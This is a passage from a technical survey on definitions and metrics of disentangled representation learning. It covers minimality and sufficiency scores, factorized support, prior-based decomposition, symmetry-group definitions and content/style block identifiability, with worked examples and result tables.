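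A theorem in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, August 2026) describes this trade-off more generally. It covers labelled properties, each with its own latent dimension, and all linear ways of rearranging the representation. The paper measures alignment by how strongly each dimension correlates with its own property. Alignment is highest without any further constraint, lower (or at best equal) if the dimensions must be uncorrelated with each other, and lowest if each dimension must be uncorrelated with every property except its own.

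For two properties with a correlation of 0.8 that the representation contains in full, their formulas give the following correlations between each dimension and its property:

| Constraint | Correlation with its own property |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated with each other | (√1.8 + √0.2)/2 ≈ 0.89 |
| Dimensions uncorrelated with the other property | √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 |

The last constraint is close to the usual form of modularity. To satisfy it, the dimension for foot length has to drop everything foot length shares with height. The dimension then represents foot length relative to height, which is a different property.

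### Minimal and sufficient dimensions

Almudévar and Ortega rebuild the definition of disentanglement around conditional information. They divide the properties of an image into factors, which matter for a task, and *nuisances*, which do not, such as the shadow next to a fruit. Suppose latent dimension zⱼ is meant to encode factor cᵢ. They ask for four properties:

- *Factors-invariance*: for someone who knows cᵢ, zⱼ adds nothing about the other factors.
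- *Nuisances-invariance*: for someone who knows cᵢ, zⱼ adds nothing about the nuisances.
- *Representations-invariance*: for someone who knows zⱼ, the other latent dimensions add nothing about cᵢ.
- *Explicitness*: for someone who knows the whole representation, the image adds nothing about cᵢ.

The first is a conditional version of modularity, and the third is a conditional version of compactness. The code that copies shape and colour has all four properties, however strongly the two factors depend on each other.

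Two simpler conditions together imply every property on the list. A dimension is *minimal* for its factor if I(zⱼ; x | cᵢ) = 0, meaning it contains no information about the image x beyond that factor. It is *sufficient* if I(cᵢ; x | zⱼ) = 0, meaning it contains everything the image reveals about the factor. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a minimal dimension has factors-invariance and nuisances-invariance (Theorem 1), and that sufficiency is equivalent to representations-invariance and explicitness together (Theorem 2).

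Theorem 1 holds in one direction only. Suppose a dimension records the shape of a fruit and also whether either the fruit was ripe or the sun was shining, but not both. If ripeness and sunshine are independent and each has a probability of one half, this extra bit gives no information about either of them alone. The dimension therefore passes both invariance tests, but it isn't minimal, because it contains more than the shape. Almudévar and Ortega consider detecting such cases an advantage of measuring minimality directly. Measuring it directly is also more practical, since hardly any dataset has labels for nuisances.

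Real representations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so they turn each one into a score between 0 and 1:

minimality of zⱼ for cᵢ = I(zⱼ; cᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x)

sufficiency of zⱼ for cᵢ = I(zⱼ; cᵢ) / I(cᵢ; x)

They estimate the mutual information with bins, as is usual for MIG. If the image determines both the code and the factor, the denominators are the entropies H(zⱼ) and H(cᵢ). To score a representation's minimality, they take each dimension's highest minimality across the factors and average these values over the dimensions. To score its sufficiency, they take the highest sufficiency any dimension has for each factor and average these values over the factors.

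The formulas give these values for three codes for the fruits, the last of which has only one dimension:

| Code | MIG | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, colour | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape, whether the colour is usual | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Colour only | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |

Only the copying code gets full marks for both minimality and sufficiency, whereas MIG ranks it last.

The code that keeps only the colour cannot distinguish a yellow strawberry from a banana. If 99% of fruits had their usual colour instead of 90%, the colour would carry 0.92 bits of information about the shape, and the sufficiency of this code would rise to 0.96, although it would still get every yellow strawberry wrong. Rare combinations hardly affect the score because mutual information weights each combination by how often it occurs. On a test set that contains each of the four combinations equally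 often, the sufficiency of the same code falls to 0.5. Researchers can easily assemble such a test set from a complete grid, but for natural data they would have to search for examples of the rare combinations.

Almudévar and Ortega first tested the scores on constructed codes with four factors, each with five values. One setting controlled how dependent the factors were, and another controlled how much each dimension mixed them. Minimality and sufficiency were the only scores that both equalled 1 for all unmixed codes and rose with dependence for mixed ones. They report that MIG stayed below 1 even for an unmixed code with independent factors. By its formula, MIG should be 1 in that case apart from sampling error, so the low score may come from how they estimated it. When they added a nuisance to each dimension, only minimality fell.

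It is debatable whether a score should rise when factors are dependent. If one dimension stores both the shape and the colour of a fruit, its minimality is 0.5 when the factors are independent and 1/1.469 ≈ 0.68 in the dataset above. Almudévar and Ortega want this increase because the extra information about colour is now largely information about shape. But Joshi and colleagues want a score to stay the same as long as the encoder does, and by that standard the increase is an error. The two groups seem to be measuring different things. Minimality describes the information in a code for a particular population of images, while Joshi and colleagues want a score to describe the function that computes the code.

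Almudévar and Ortega used 36 trained encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The data had zero to three correlated pairs of factors, or one factor correlated with all the others. They checked how well each score predicted the accuracy of a random forest given a single latent dimension and 1,000 training examples. With independent factors, sufficiency had the strongest rank correlation with accuracy, and most other scores also did reasonably well. As dependence increased, sufficiency's correlation held steady while the others' fell sharply. This is less surprising given that sufficiency itself measures how much one dimension reveals about a factor.

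Minimality was the only score that consistently agreed with a test of whether a dimension stays the same when someone changes the other factors. This agreement is stronger support because the two calculations differ more.

Both scores need factor labels. They also depend on sorting values into bins. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a factor or its code, and training cannot optimise the scores directly because binning is not a smooth operation.

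### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, keep the one-to-one match as the goal, but replace the assumption of independent factors by a weaker one. The *support* of a distribution is the set of combinations that can occur at all. It is factorised if it contains every combination of the values that the single factors can take:

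S(p(z)) = S(p(z₁)) × S(p(z₂)) × … × S(p(z_M))

Independence implies a factorised support, but the reverse is not true. The fruits have a factorised support because all four combinations occur, whether yellow strawberries are 25% of the dataset or 0.001%. In Roth and colleagues' example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

To encourage a factorised support in training, they compare the codes in a batch of images with all the combinations that their coordinates can form. The *Hausdorff distance* between the two sets is the largest distance from any combination to its nearest actual code. For example, the coordinates of the codes (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) can also form (0, 1), which is missing from the batch and is 1 away from its nearest codes. The Hausdorff distance for this batch is therefore 1, and adding an image with the code (0, 1) would reduce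 it to 0.

Since no dataset of realistic size contains every combination of many factors, Roth and colleagues add up this distance over pairs of latent dimensions. A reconstruction term stops the encoder from mapping all images to the same point, which would also make the distance zero. The criterion, which they call Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS), needs no factor labels.

The definition distinguishes rare combinations from impossible ones, but this estimate can confuse them when the batch is small. In a batch of 64 fruits from the dataset above, the chance of finding no yellow strawberry is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If only one fruit in a thousand were a yellow strawberry, the chance would be about 94%. In most batches, the correct code's support would then look as if it were not factorised, and training would push the encoder away from that code.

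Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models. They used correlated images for training and uncorrelated ones for testing, which avoids the problem of scoring a code on dependent factors. The table shows the median D of a β-VAE, before and after they added HFS:

| Correlations in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| One pair | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.28 |
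| Two pairs | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.17 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 → 0.48 | Too few factors | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.12 → 0.16 |

HFS improved the median in every case, including those without correlations. On MPI3D, the best setting for the β-VAE's own penalty was zero, so HFS was the only penalty in use. But correlations still lowered D a lot. With three correlated pairs, D on Shapes3D was about half of what it was without any, and on dSprites even one correlated pair kept it at 0.20 or below.

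*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller drop with a different method, which mixes parts of the codes of several images and requires the result to be a valid image. On Shapes3D, its average DCI score was 0.84 without correlations and 0.80 with three correlated pairs of factors. This difference could be due to chance, since there were three runs per setting and the standard deviation was about 0.1 in the uncorrelated case.

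Wang and Jordan (2021) had independently arrived at factorised support in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* by asking what can be observed if factors do not cause one another. They proposed a way to score it without labels and gave a theorem that a factorised support identifies the factors, up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

The theorem was wrong as first stated. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, gave a counterexample with two factors that are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. Their map rotates each point within 0.9 of the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, and leaves all other points fixed. With the settings in their illustration, a point at distance 0.5 turns by 3.6 · (0.5 − 0.9) = −1.44 radians, so (0.5, 0) moves to about (0.07, −0.50). The new coordinates mix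 both factors but still fill the same square. Wang and Jordan added an assumption that excludes such cases, but Ghosh and colleagues consider it unclear what that assumption means for the process that generates the data.

The fruits are a simpler counterexample. In the code that records the shape and whether the colour is usual, all four combinations also occur, so the support is factorised even though the second dimension is entangled. A disentangled code should therefore have a factorised support when all combinations are possible, but this property is not enough to define disentanglement. As with independence, some of the gains in the experiments must come from the network's architecture and training, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge.

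### Decomposition instead of disentanglement

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, go further and stop relying on a list of true factors. They doubt that most real datasets have a well-defined list, and any that exists probably has far more factors than the representation has dimensions, so not every factor could have its own dimension. They instead define *decomposition*, which has two parts.

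A VAE assigns each image a distribution over codes, and the distributions of different images should overlap, but not too much. If they never overlap, the network can use the latent space as a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes belong to unrelated images. If they overlap too much, a code no longer identifies the image it came from.

The distribution of codes across the whole dataset should also match a prior the researcher chooses. If the prior has independent dimensions, the result is disentanglement in the sense of independence. Other priors can specify clusters, dependence between certain dimensions, or *sparse* codes, in which most dimensions are close to zero for any given image.

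This analysis explains some of the β-VAE's behaviour. Mathieu and colleagues show that β mainly controls the overlap. The usual prior is the same bell curve in every dimension, so any rotation of the latent space leaves the training objective unchanged, provided that the encoder can rotate its clouds as well. In their experiments on dSprites, raising β with this prior did not improve the FactorVAE score. Giving the prior a different width in each dimension improved the score for the same reconstruction error. Results varied a lot among the 100 networks they trained for each setting.

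To control the two parts separately, they subtract a second penalty from the β-VAE's objective:

α · D(q(z), p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of the codes over the whole dataset, p(z) is the prior and D is a measure of how much they differ. They tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, with a prior under which each dimension is close to zero 80% of the time. Trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different dimensions, and one dimension controlled the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. A shirt has no value for this property, so no complete grid of factors could include it. A sparse prior handles such cases, which the strict definition cannot even express.

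For the fruits, a suitable prior would have four clusters with weights of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%. The copying code then fits perfectly, and the penalty of 0.531 bits disappears. This prior also excludes the entangled code, which would need the two heavy clusters side by side instead of at opposite corners. The only binary codes that match it store shape and colour separately, possibly in a different order or with the values swapped. Matching the prior doesn't identify the original factors if they have bell-curve distributions, because infinitely many mixtures have the same correlation.

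The yellow strawberry gets its own cluster only because someone knew that it existed and how common it was. With a prior of two clusters, the network would have to group it with either the bananas or the other strawberries, and the definition would accept either result. Decomposition needs no factor labels, but the choice of prior supplies some of the information that labels would. Mathieu and colleagues call this choice subjective, and argue that preferring independent dimensions is just as subjective. A perfect match to the prior shows that the codes have the chosen structure, but not that any dimension corresponds to a property someone cares about.

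### Correlations hidden inside a label

Conditioning on factor labels works only if the labels are detailed enough. Suppose strawberries came in a large and a small variety, and nearly all yellow strawberries were of the small variety. Even among fruits labelled "strawberry", the exact outline would then help predict colour. A method that makes the codes for fruit type and colour independent given that label would have to remove details of the outline or of the colour.

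Hu and Chen (2026) study this problem in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*. They call the unlabelled varieties *modes*, and the dependence between modes and other factors a *hidden correlation*. In their main example, sensors record people's movements, and the labels give the activity and the person. "Walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and one person hardly ever walks briskly. Because brisk walking resembles running, a network may learn to classify such movements by that person as running, and will then be wrong if the person starts to walk briskly.

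Conditioning on the mode instead of the activity would solve this, but nobody has labelled the modes. Hu and Chen therefore cluster the network's codes within each activity, treat the clusters as modes, and repeat both steps during training. Errors can compound in this loop. If a cluster mixes two modes that are common in different people, making the codes independent within that cluster destroys some of the information that distinguishes the modes, which makes the next clustering worse.

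They illustrate this with a cluster that contains two modes and two people. The four combinations make up 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the data, but independence would require 25% each. Their method learns weights that correct for the difference, ideally 0.5 for the rare combinations and 1.5 for the common ones. The weights for the same person differ between the two modes, so they also indicate where to split the cluster.

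Hu and Chen compared the method with others on seven datasets. The table shows its accuracy on three of them, along with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, the conditional method of Funke and colleagues, and HFS. In the two image datasets, the correlations in the test images were the reverse of those in the training images.

| Dataset and predicted factor | Ordinary classifier | Conditioning on labels | HFS | Conditioning on modes |
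|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits: even or odd | 79.2% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| Dogs against different backgrounds: working dog or pet | 55.6% | 53.0% | 46.8% | 68.3% |
| Movement sensors: activity of new people | 71.2% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 86.2% |

Both conditioning on labels and using HFS mostly did worse than having no such constraint. For the image datasets, this was partly by design, since Hu and Chen chose the modes (the individual digits and the dog breeds) and introduced the hidden correlations themselves. The movement data are closer to natural conditions because real people's habits caused the correlations. But the modes in these data are not labeled, so the higher accuracy does not show that the clusters correspond to anything like strolling and brisk walking.

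## Symmetry and block definitions that drop the single dimension

On dSprites, the β-VAE stored orientation in two latent dimensions, roughly the cosine and sine of the angle. This is a failure under the strict definition, but the definition itself could be at fault. Several alternative definitions let a factor, or a set of factors, use as many dimensions as it needs, provided those dimensions stay separate from the rest.

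### Transformations instead of factors

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed the most influential alternative in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. They considered it unclear what "world structure" means "beyond toy datasets with a known ground truth generative process". They replaced the list of factors with a list of transformations, each of which changes one aspect of the world and leaves the others alone. For example, colour is defined as whatever changes when an object is recoloured.

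They call such transformations *symmetries*, a term from physics. A symmetry in this sense can change the picture. For example, moving an apple from a table into a bag is a symmetry because the apple remains the same.

The definition uses three terms from mathematics. A *group* is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every transformation in the set, and the result of doing any two in sequence. A *group action* specifies what the transformations do to a particular kind of thing. For example, the same quarter turn can act on a picture or on a vector of numbers.

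A *direct product* combines groups that do not interfere with each other. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) uses the example of three tables, each with a cube and a pyramid on it. One group rearranges the cubes and another the pyramids. The result is the same whichever is rearranged first, so together the groups form a direct product. Order can still matter within a group. Swapping the cubes on tables 1 and 2 and then those on tables 2 and 3 gives a different result from doing the swaps in reverse order.

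Now let G be a group that acts on the states w of the world, and suppose that it is a direct product G₁ × … × Gₙ. Let f be the whole path from a state, through the observation, to the representation. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

1. The group also acts on the representation, so every transformation of the world has a counterpart that changes the code.
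2. For every transformation g and every state w, g · f(w) = f(g · w). Encoding a state and then transforming the code gives the same result as transforming the world and then encoding it. This property is called *equivariance*.
3. The representation space splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in Gᵢ affect only Zᵢ.

In the *linear* version, each transformation must also act on its subspace by matrix multiplication. Higgins and colleagues expect this to help an agent predict the effects of its own actions, since linear rules are easier to learn.

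### The grid world

Their main example is an object on an N by N grid. It can move up, down, left and right, and it can step through N colours arranged in a circle. If it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the opposite side. Horizontal position, vertical position and colour therefore each have a *cyclic* group, in which N equal steps lead back to the start.

The following code meets the linear definition:

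f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N))

Each of the three entries is a complex number on a circle, stored as two real numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. With N = 12, each circle has 12 positions spaced 30 degrees apart. An object in column 3 has the point (0, 1) on the first circle, and a step to the right turns that point by 30 degrees and leaves the points on the other two circles unchanged. A step from column 11 to column 0 is also a 30-degree turn, so the code has no jump at the edge of the grid.

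This code uses six dimensions for three factors. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, show that a linear code needs more than one dimension per factor. On a single dimension, a step to the right can only multiply the code by a fixed number a. After N steps the object returns to its starting position, so aᴺ must be 1. This means a is 1 or −1, and the code takes at most two different values. For an object that only changes position, no two-dimensional linear code gives every position a different value, and four dimensions are necessary.

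The non-linear version does allow one dimension per factor, if the code can jump where a factor wraps around. Higgins and colleagues trained a variant of the β-VAE on images of a grid world and found one dimension for each position coordinate and one for colour. The model had lost the grid's circular structure, because opposite edges had distant codes, but they accepted the result as an approximation. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues still say that the usual methods only approximate the definition and struggle to scale.

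The definition keeps modularity, but for subspaces instead of single dimensions. It drops compactness and the requirement that factors line up with the coordinates. For the household robot, moving the cup by 1 shifts the code by (0.71, 0.71), and moving the knife by 1 shifts it by (0.71, −0.71). Each object has its own direction, which is a valid subspace, so the code satisfies this definition even though it is fully entangled under the strict one.

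Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that an encoder that gives every state the same code also meets all three conditions for every decomposition, even in the linear version. No transformation changes the code, so the effects of different transformations cannot mix. A usable definition must therefore also require that different states get different codes.

### Which decomposition to use

Rotations in three dimensions show what the symmetry definition can contribute. Rotations about the x, y and z axes interfere with each other, because the result depends on the order in which they are applied. The maker of a dataset could still easily list them as three factors, which seems natural. Suppose an arrow points straight up, along the z axis. A quarter turn about the x axis lays it along the negative y axis, and a quarter turn about the y axis then leaves it there. In the reverse order, the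 turn about the y axis lays the arrow along the positive x axis, and the turn about the x axis leaves it there.

The group of 3D rotations is therefore not a direct product of rotations about the three axes. No representation can give each axis its own subspace, so all rotations must share one. Colour can still have a separate subspace, since recolouring an object and turning it do not affect each other. The nine entries of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix would be one linear code for the rotations. The strict definition permits a list of three angles, even though the symmetry definition shows that the angles do not vary separately.

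In other cases, several decompositions are possible. For example, position in the grid world can be one factor or two. If all movements form a single group, any description of the position works, including distance and direction from the centre. If horizontal and vertical movements are separate groups, distance and direction don't work, because a step to the right generally changes both.

A decomposition can also go further than anyone wants. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with a cyclic group of four elements, but that group is not a direct product of smaller groups. In a product of two two-element groups, doing any transformation twice returns to the start, whereas taking a single step twice in the cyclic group goes only halfway around.

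With six steps, the hue does split into two factors, because 6 = 2 × 3 and 2 and 3 share no divisor other than 1. Suppose the colours are red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, in that order. Jumping three steps swaps each colour with its opposite, such as red with cyan. Jumping two steps cycles through red, green and blue, or through the other three. One factor is the pair of opposites a colour belongs to, and the other is the trio it belongs to. A representation could separate these factors perfectly, although few people would think of them as separate properties.

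Some decompositions mix properties that people would normally separate. The columns and colours of the grid world can be numbered from 0 to N − 1. One basic transformation could then be "step right and change to the next colour", and the other "change to the next colour". Together they generate all horizontal moves and colour changes, and the groups they each generate form a direct product. The matching code stores the column x and the difference c − x modulo N, where c is the colour. This code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition but entangled with respect to the usual one, because a plain step to the right changes both numbers.

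Higgins and colleagues are aware of this problem, and they assume that the world has a *natural* decomposition that is already known. They suggest that an agent might discover it by acting, since gravity makes vertical movements different from horizontal ones, but they leave this for future work. Their definition therefore still requires a choice, now between decompositions rather than between several valid lists of factors.

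### Changes that do not form a group

A group requires that every transformation apply to every state and have a reverse. Even dSprites does not meet this condition, because a heart at the right edge of the picture cannot move further right and the largest heart cannot grow. The grid world avoids the problem only because its edges are joined. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, left out the standard disentanglement datasets because they have no clear group structure. In this respect the symmetry definition covers fewer controlled datasets than the strict one.

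Interactions between objects cause similar problems. If two objects share the grid, one cannot move freely when it is next to the other. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that this breaks the group structure, although the structure may survive locally. They also mention irreversible actions, such as eating an item. Ageing is a harder case because one can define "ten years younger" on paper but cannot apply it to a person, and it has no meaning for a five-year-old.

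Occlusion can violate the second condition. Suppose one scene has a cup hidden behind a box and another has the same box with no cup. The two images are identical, so they have the same code. After the box slides aside, the images differ and their codes must differ too, but no rule can transform one code into two different ones. Higgins and colleagues reply that an observer can often resolve such cases by moving to look behind the box. A robot can do this, but it isn't possible for someone who has only a photograph.

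### Why still images are not enough

Even in a world with a perfect group structure, a collection of images does not show what the transformations do. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove this with worlds that have the same states but order them differently. For example, an object's colour might change from red to green to blue and back to red in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds can produce the same set of images, so only someone who sees a transformation happen can tell them apart.

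The theorem applies to a code paired with a rule for how transformations act on it. If the pair fails, the code may still work with a different rule. With three colours on a circle, reversing their order only reverses the direction of the turn. With four, the code itself can be wrong. Suppose the code places red, yellow, green and blue at quarter turns, but the real order is red, green, yellow, blue. A matrix that sends red to the opposite point, green, must also send green back to red, but in the real order yellow follows green.

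An encoder can guess the order of the positions from the pixels, since neighbouring positions look alike. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues obtained good position codes from still images. They needed transitions (an image, an action and the next image) only to learn how the codes change. For a linear code, they trained the encoder and one matrix per action together on 15,000 transitions, and the matrices came very close to the ideal rotations.

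However, they had specified in advance that horizontal moves could affect only the first two dimensions and vertical moves only the other two. When they did not constrain the matrices, the model still learned linear rules but mixed the two directions, so observing actions was enough to learn the symmetries but not to separate them.

They also tested whether such codes make it easier to predict which action connects two images. The linear code did best with small classifiers, and the non-linear one did best with little data. They described the advantage as not very substantial and the task as simple.

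### Continuous encoders and nearly symmetric images

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, trained a VAE and two of its variants on handwritten digits in ten orientations. When the dataset contained only the digit 4, the models learned a dimension that roughly rotated the digit. With all ten digits, every model failed to learn such a dimension, and the effect of a rotation spread over many dimensions.

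Supervision did not solve the problem. Another model received the angle between two images and had to rotate only its first two latent dimensions by that angle, as the linear definition requires. On 2,000 simple shapes in all orientations, it often replaced the shape with a different, stereotypical one.

Their explanation uses images of three pixels in a row. A transformation shifts each pixel by one place and moves the last one to the front, so the image (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 0) again. A position subspace needs three separate points for these images, and it has to use the same three points for every other image, or it would contain information about what the image shows. But the black image (0, 0, 0) does not change when it shifts, so it has only one code and cannot occupy three points.

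Leaving out the black image does not help much. The three shifts of (0.001, 0, 0) look almost identical, yet their position codes must lie as far apart as those of (1, 0, 0), so an encoder that separates them must change abruptly near black. Similarly, an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner looks nearly the same after a 120-degree turn, but its orientation code must change by a third of a circle.

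The general theorem is that no continuous encoder can separate a finite group into its own subspace when the group acts on the space of all possible images. The usual neural networks are continuous, but they can approximate a jump with a very steep slope, and the theorem does not determine how good that approximation can get. The theorem also concerns all possible images, while a particular dataset may contain no symmetric ones, as with the collection of 4s. This exception does not cover natural images, which include symmetric objects such as plates, balls and bottles.

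Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore also drop the separate subspaces. They call a representation disentangled if each kind of transformation has its own operator, which may change the entire code. This removes the jumps and permits transformations that interfere with each other, such as rotations and translations. In their experiments, even a linear encoder learned both rotations and translations on simple shapes. They leave open how to treat local deformations, scenes with several objects, and objects that turn in depth.

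This definition is so permissive that an encoder that copies the pixels of the three-pixel images would satisfy it, because shifting the image is already an operator on the code. Raw pixels are the standard example of an entangled description, yet they qualify without any learning. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge that one could learn operators directly on images. They see the encoder's role as arranging the information conveniently and removing what is useless, but their definition requires neither.

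### Measuring the linear version

Tonnaer and colleagues turned the linear definition with separate subspaces into a score. Suppose all images of an object come from one starting image by known rotations g₁, …, g_N. If the encoder h is equivariant, rotating each code back by the known angle should give the same point every time. The score measures how far the points scatter:

(1/N) Σₙ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ · h(xₙ) − M‖²

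Here ρ(g) is the matrix that represents the rotation g in the latent space, and M is the mean of the codes after rotating them back. Zero is the best score.

The right matrices are usually unknown, so the practical version searches for them. For each factor, it finds the plane in which the codes vary most when only that factor changes. It then rotates the codes back by different integer multiples of the known angle, keeps the multiple that leaves the least scatter, and averages the results over the factors.

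For example, suppose an encoder places the orientations 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating each point back by its orientation puts all four at (1, 0), so the scatter is zero. If the encoder places them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line, rotating back by the best multiple of the orientation still leaves 60% of the variance.

The table compares eight methods that were not designed for symmetries with a method that Tonnaer and colleagues built around their score. The last column shows their method's mutual information gap, where higher is better.

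| Dataset | Transformations | Best of eight other methods | Symmetry method | Its MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Two directions of movement | 0.634 | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Arrow | Rotation and colour | 1.013 | 0.000 | 0.027 |
| Airplane | Rotation in depth and colour | 0.994 | 0.132 | 0.021 |
| ModelNet40 | Rotation of 626 airplane models | 0.281 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| COIL-100 | Rotation of 100 photographed objects | 0.400 | 0.112 | 0.013 |

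On Square, a code with a perfect symmetry score has a MIG of almost zero, as expected for a sine and cosine code. Both scores are correct by their own definitions, so a published MIG near zero can come from either a useless code or an ideal circular one.

The comparison favours the symmetry method, as Tonnaer and colleagues recognise. The method is given the group in advance, has a circular latent space for each cyclic factor, and is trained on the score itself. It does not need the transformation for every image, though. On Square, it scored 0.000 with only 512 labelled pairs, which involve a quarter of the images. The method of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues scored 0.012 on its original environment, but Tonnaer and colleagues could not get reasonable results from it on their own datasets.

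COIL-100 comes closest to natural data. It consists of photographs, 72 of each object, but a turntable set the angle and the background is black, so it is a controlled dataset like SmallNORB. Only the rotation is described by a group. Object identity is not, since no transformation turns a toy cat into a piece of wood, and the method stored it in five ordinary dimensions. The rotation block therefore has a known structure, while the definition requires hardly anything of the identity block.

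### Blocks without groups

Many methods go further and use blocks without any symmetry group. Wang and colleagues distinguish dimension-wise methods, which give each detailed factor one or a few dimensions, from vector-wise methods, which give a whole vector to each of a few broad factors, typically a person's identity and pose. They observe that researchers test dimension-wise methods on simple synthetic data and use vector-wise ones on real scenes, for example to swap the identities of people in pictures or to analyse videos. They say this is because practical applications usually involve only a few broad factors. This is a reason to prefer blocks, but it doesn't show that the blocks in such systems are cleanly separated.

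In its simplest form, a block definition divides the factors into sets and requires that each block of latent dimensions be an invertible function of its own set. How strict this is depends entirely on the division, as the factors of dSprites show:

| Division of the factors | What the code may still mix |
|---|---|
| Five blocks with one factor each | Nothing |
| Shape, scale and orientation in one block, the two positions in another | Shape with scale and orientation, horizontal with vertical position |
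| One block with all five factors | Everything |

If every block also has a single dimension, the first row is the strict definition. The second row suits this dataset better, because a heart's angle requires an entangled dimension, which does no harm inside a common block.

### What can be proved about content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study the division that results when a program alters photographs at random, for example by cropping or recolouring them. They define *content* c as everything the alterations never change and *style* s as everything they can change. An encoder *block-identifies* the content if its output ĉ contains all the information about c and nothing else, so that

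ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h.

Their theorems do not require independent factors, and the content may even influence the style. For example, a hare's colour may depend on its being a hare. But they do make other assumptions:

- The observation is a smooth and invertible function of content and style.
- Every combination of content and style is possible.
- Each style variable has some chance of changing between the two versions of an image, alone or together with others, and can vary freely in a small range around its old value.
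- The number of content variables is known.

The version closest to common practice trains an encoder g to minimise

E[ ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² ] − H(g(x))

where x is the original image, x̃ is the altered one and H is the entropy of the codes, which is large when they are spread evenly over their range. The first term pulls the codes of both versions together. By itself, it would accept an encoder that gives every image the same code. The entropy term rules this out.

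The proof combines the two terms. If the code depended on a style variable, it would differ between the two versions whenever that variable changed, and the first term could not reach zero. So at the optimum the code depends only on content, and it must retain all of the content to fill its range evenly. Contrastive learning, which pulls two versions of an image together and pushes different images apart, approximates this objective when the number of images is large.

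In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted the content from the code with an R² of at least 0.98 in every setting. For style, R² was 0.07 when all variables were independent and every style variable changed each time, but 0.80 when style depended on content. The higher value is consistent with the theorem, because much of the style can then be predicted from the content.

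Results on images were less tidy. They rendered objects of seven classes, such as hares, dragons and teapots, and checked what the code retained after training with different alterations. The table gives the accuracy for the class and R² for two other factors:

| Alteration | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
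| Rotation of the image | 33% | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

None of these alterations changes the object's class, for example from hare to dragon, so class should count as content in every row. With small crops alone, the encoder identified the class no better than guessing among the seven options, apparently because background hue was an easier way to match two crops of the same image. When the researchers changed the true factors before rendering instead of altering the finished image, the encoder always retained the class. The theory therefore fits changes to factors better than it fits the alterations people apply to photographs.

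The size of the block matters too. With too few dimensions, the encoder captured only part of the content, mixed together, and with too many it also stored some style. For natural photographs, nobody knows the right number.

The alterations also determine what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging. Randomly recolouring photographs of skin makes colour part of style, so the encoder learns to discard it, although a doctor may need it for a diagnosis. The same applies to identity and pose, where whether glasses belong to a person's identity depends on whether the person wears them in all of the training pictures.

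Even when a model separates the blocks perfectly, the block definition doesn't restrict how each block encodes its factors. The function h can be any invertible function, so if the content consists of a cup's position and a knife's position, every dimension of the content block may mix the two nonlinearly, so that no matrix can separate them. If a single block held all the factors, any encoder that loses no information would meet the definition. A claim that a model separates content from style is therefore much weaker than a claim that it separates five factors, even if both models score perfectly. The linear symmetry definition is stricter, since it also requires the contents of a block to change by a fixed matrix.

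A classifier that uses the whole block can still work despite this, but someone who wants to edit one property of a face needs smaller blocks. Shu and colleagues' rules for combining different kinds of image pairs offer a way to get them. However, each further division requires another kind of pair, which someone has to find or stage for natural photographs.

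## Causal definitions based on changing one factor at a time

Causal definitions of disentanglement are based on changing some factors and not others, as when someone finds or stages a pair of photographs that differ in one respect. Under these definitions, two factors can be dependent in a dataset and still count as separate if someone could set one without altering the process that produces the other.

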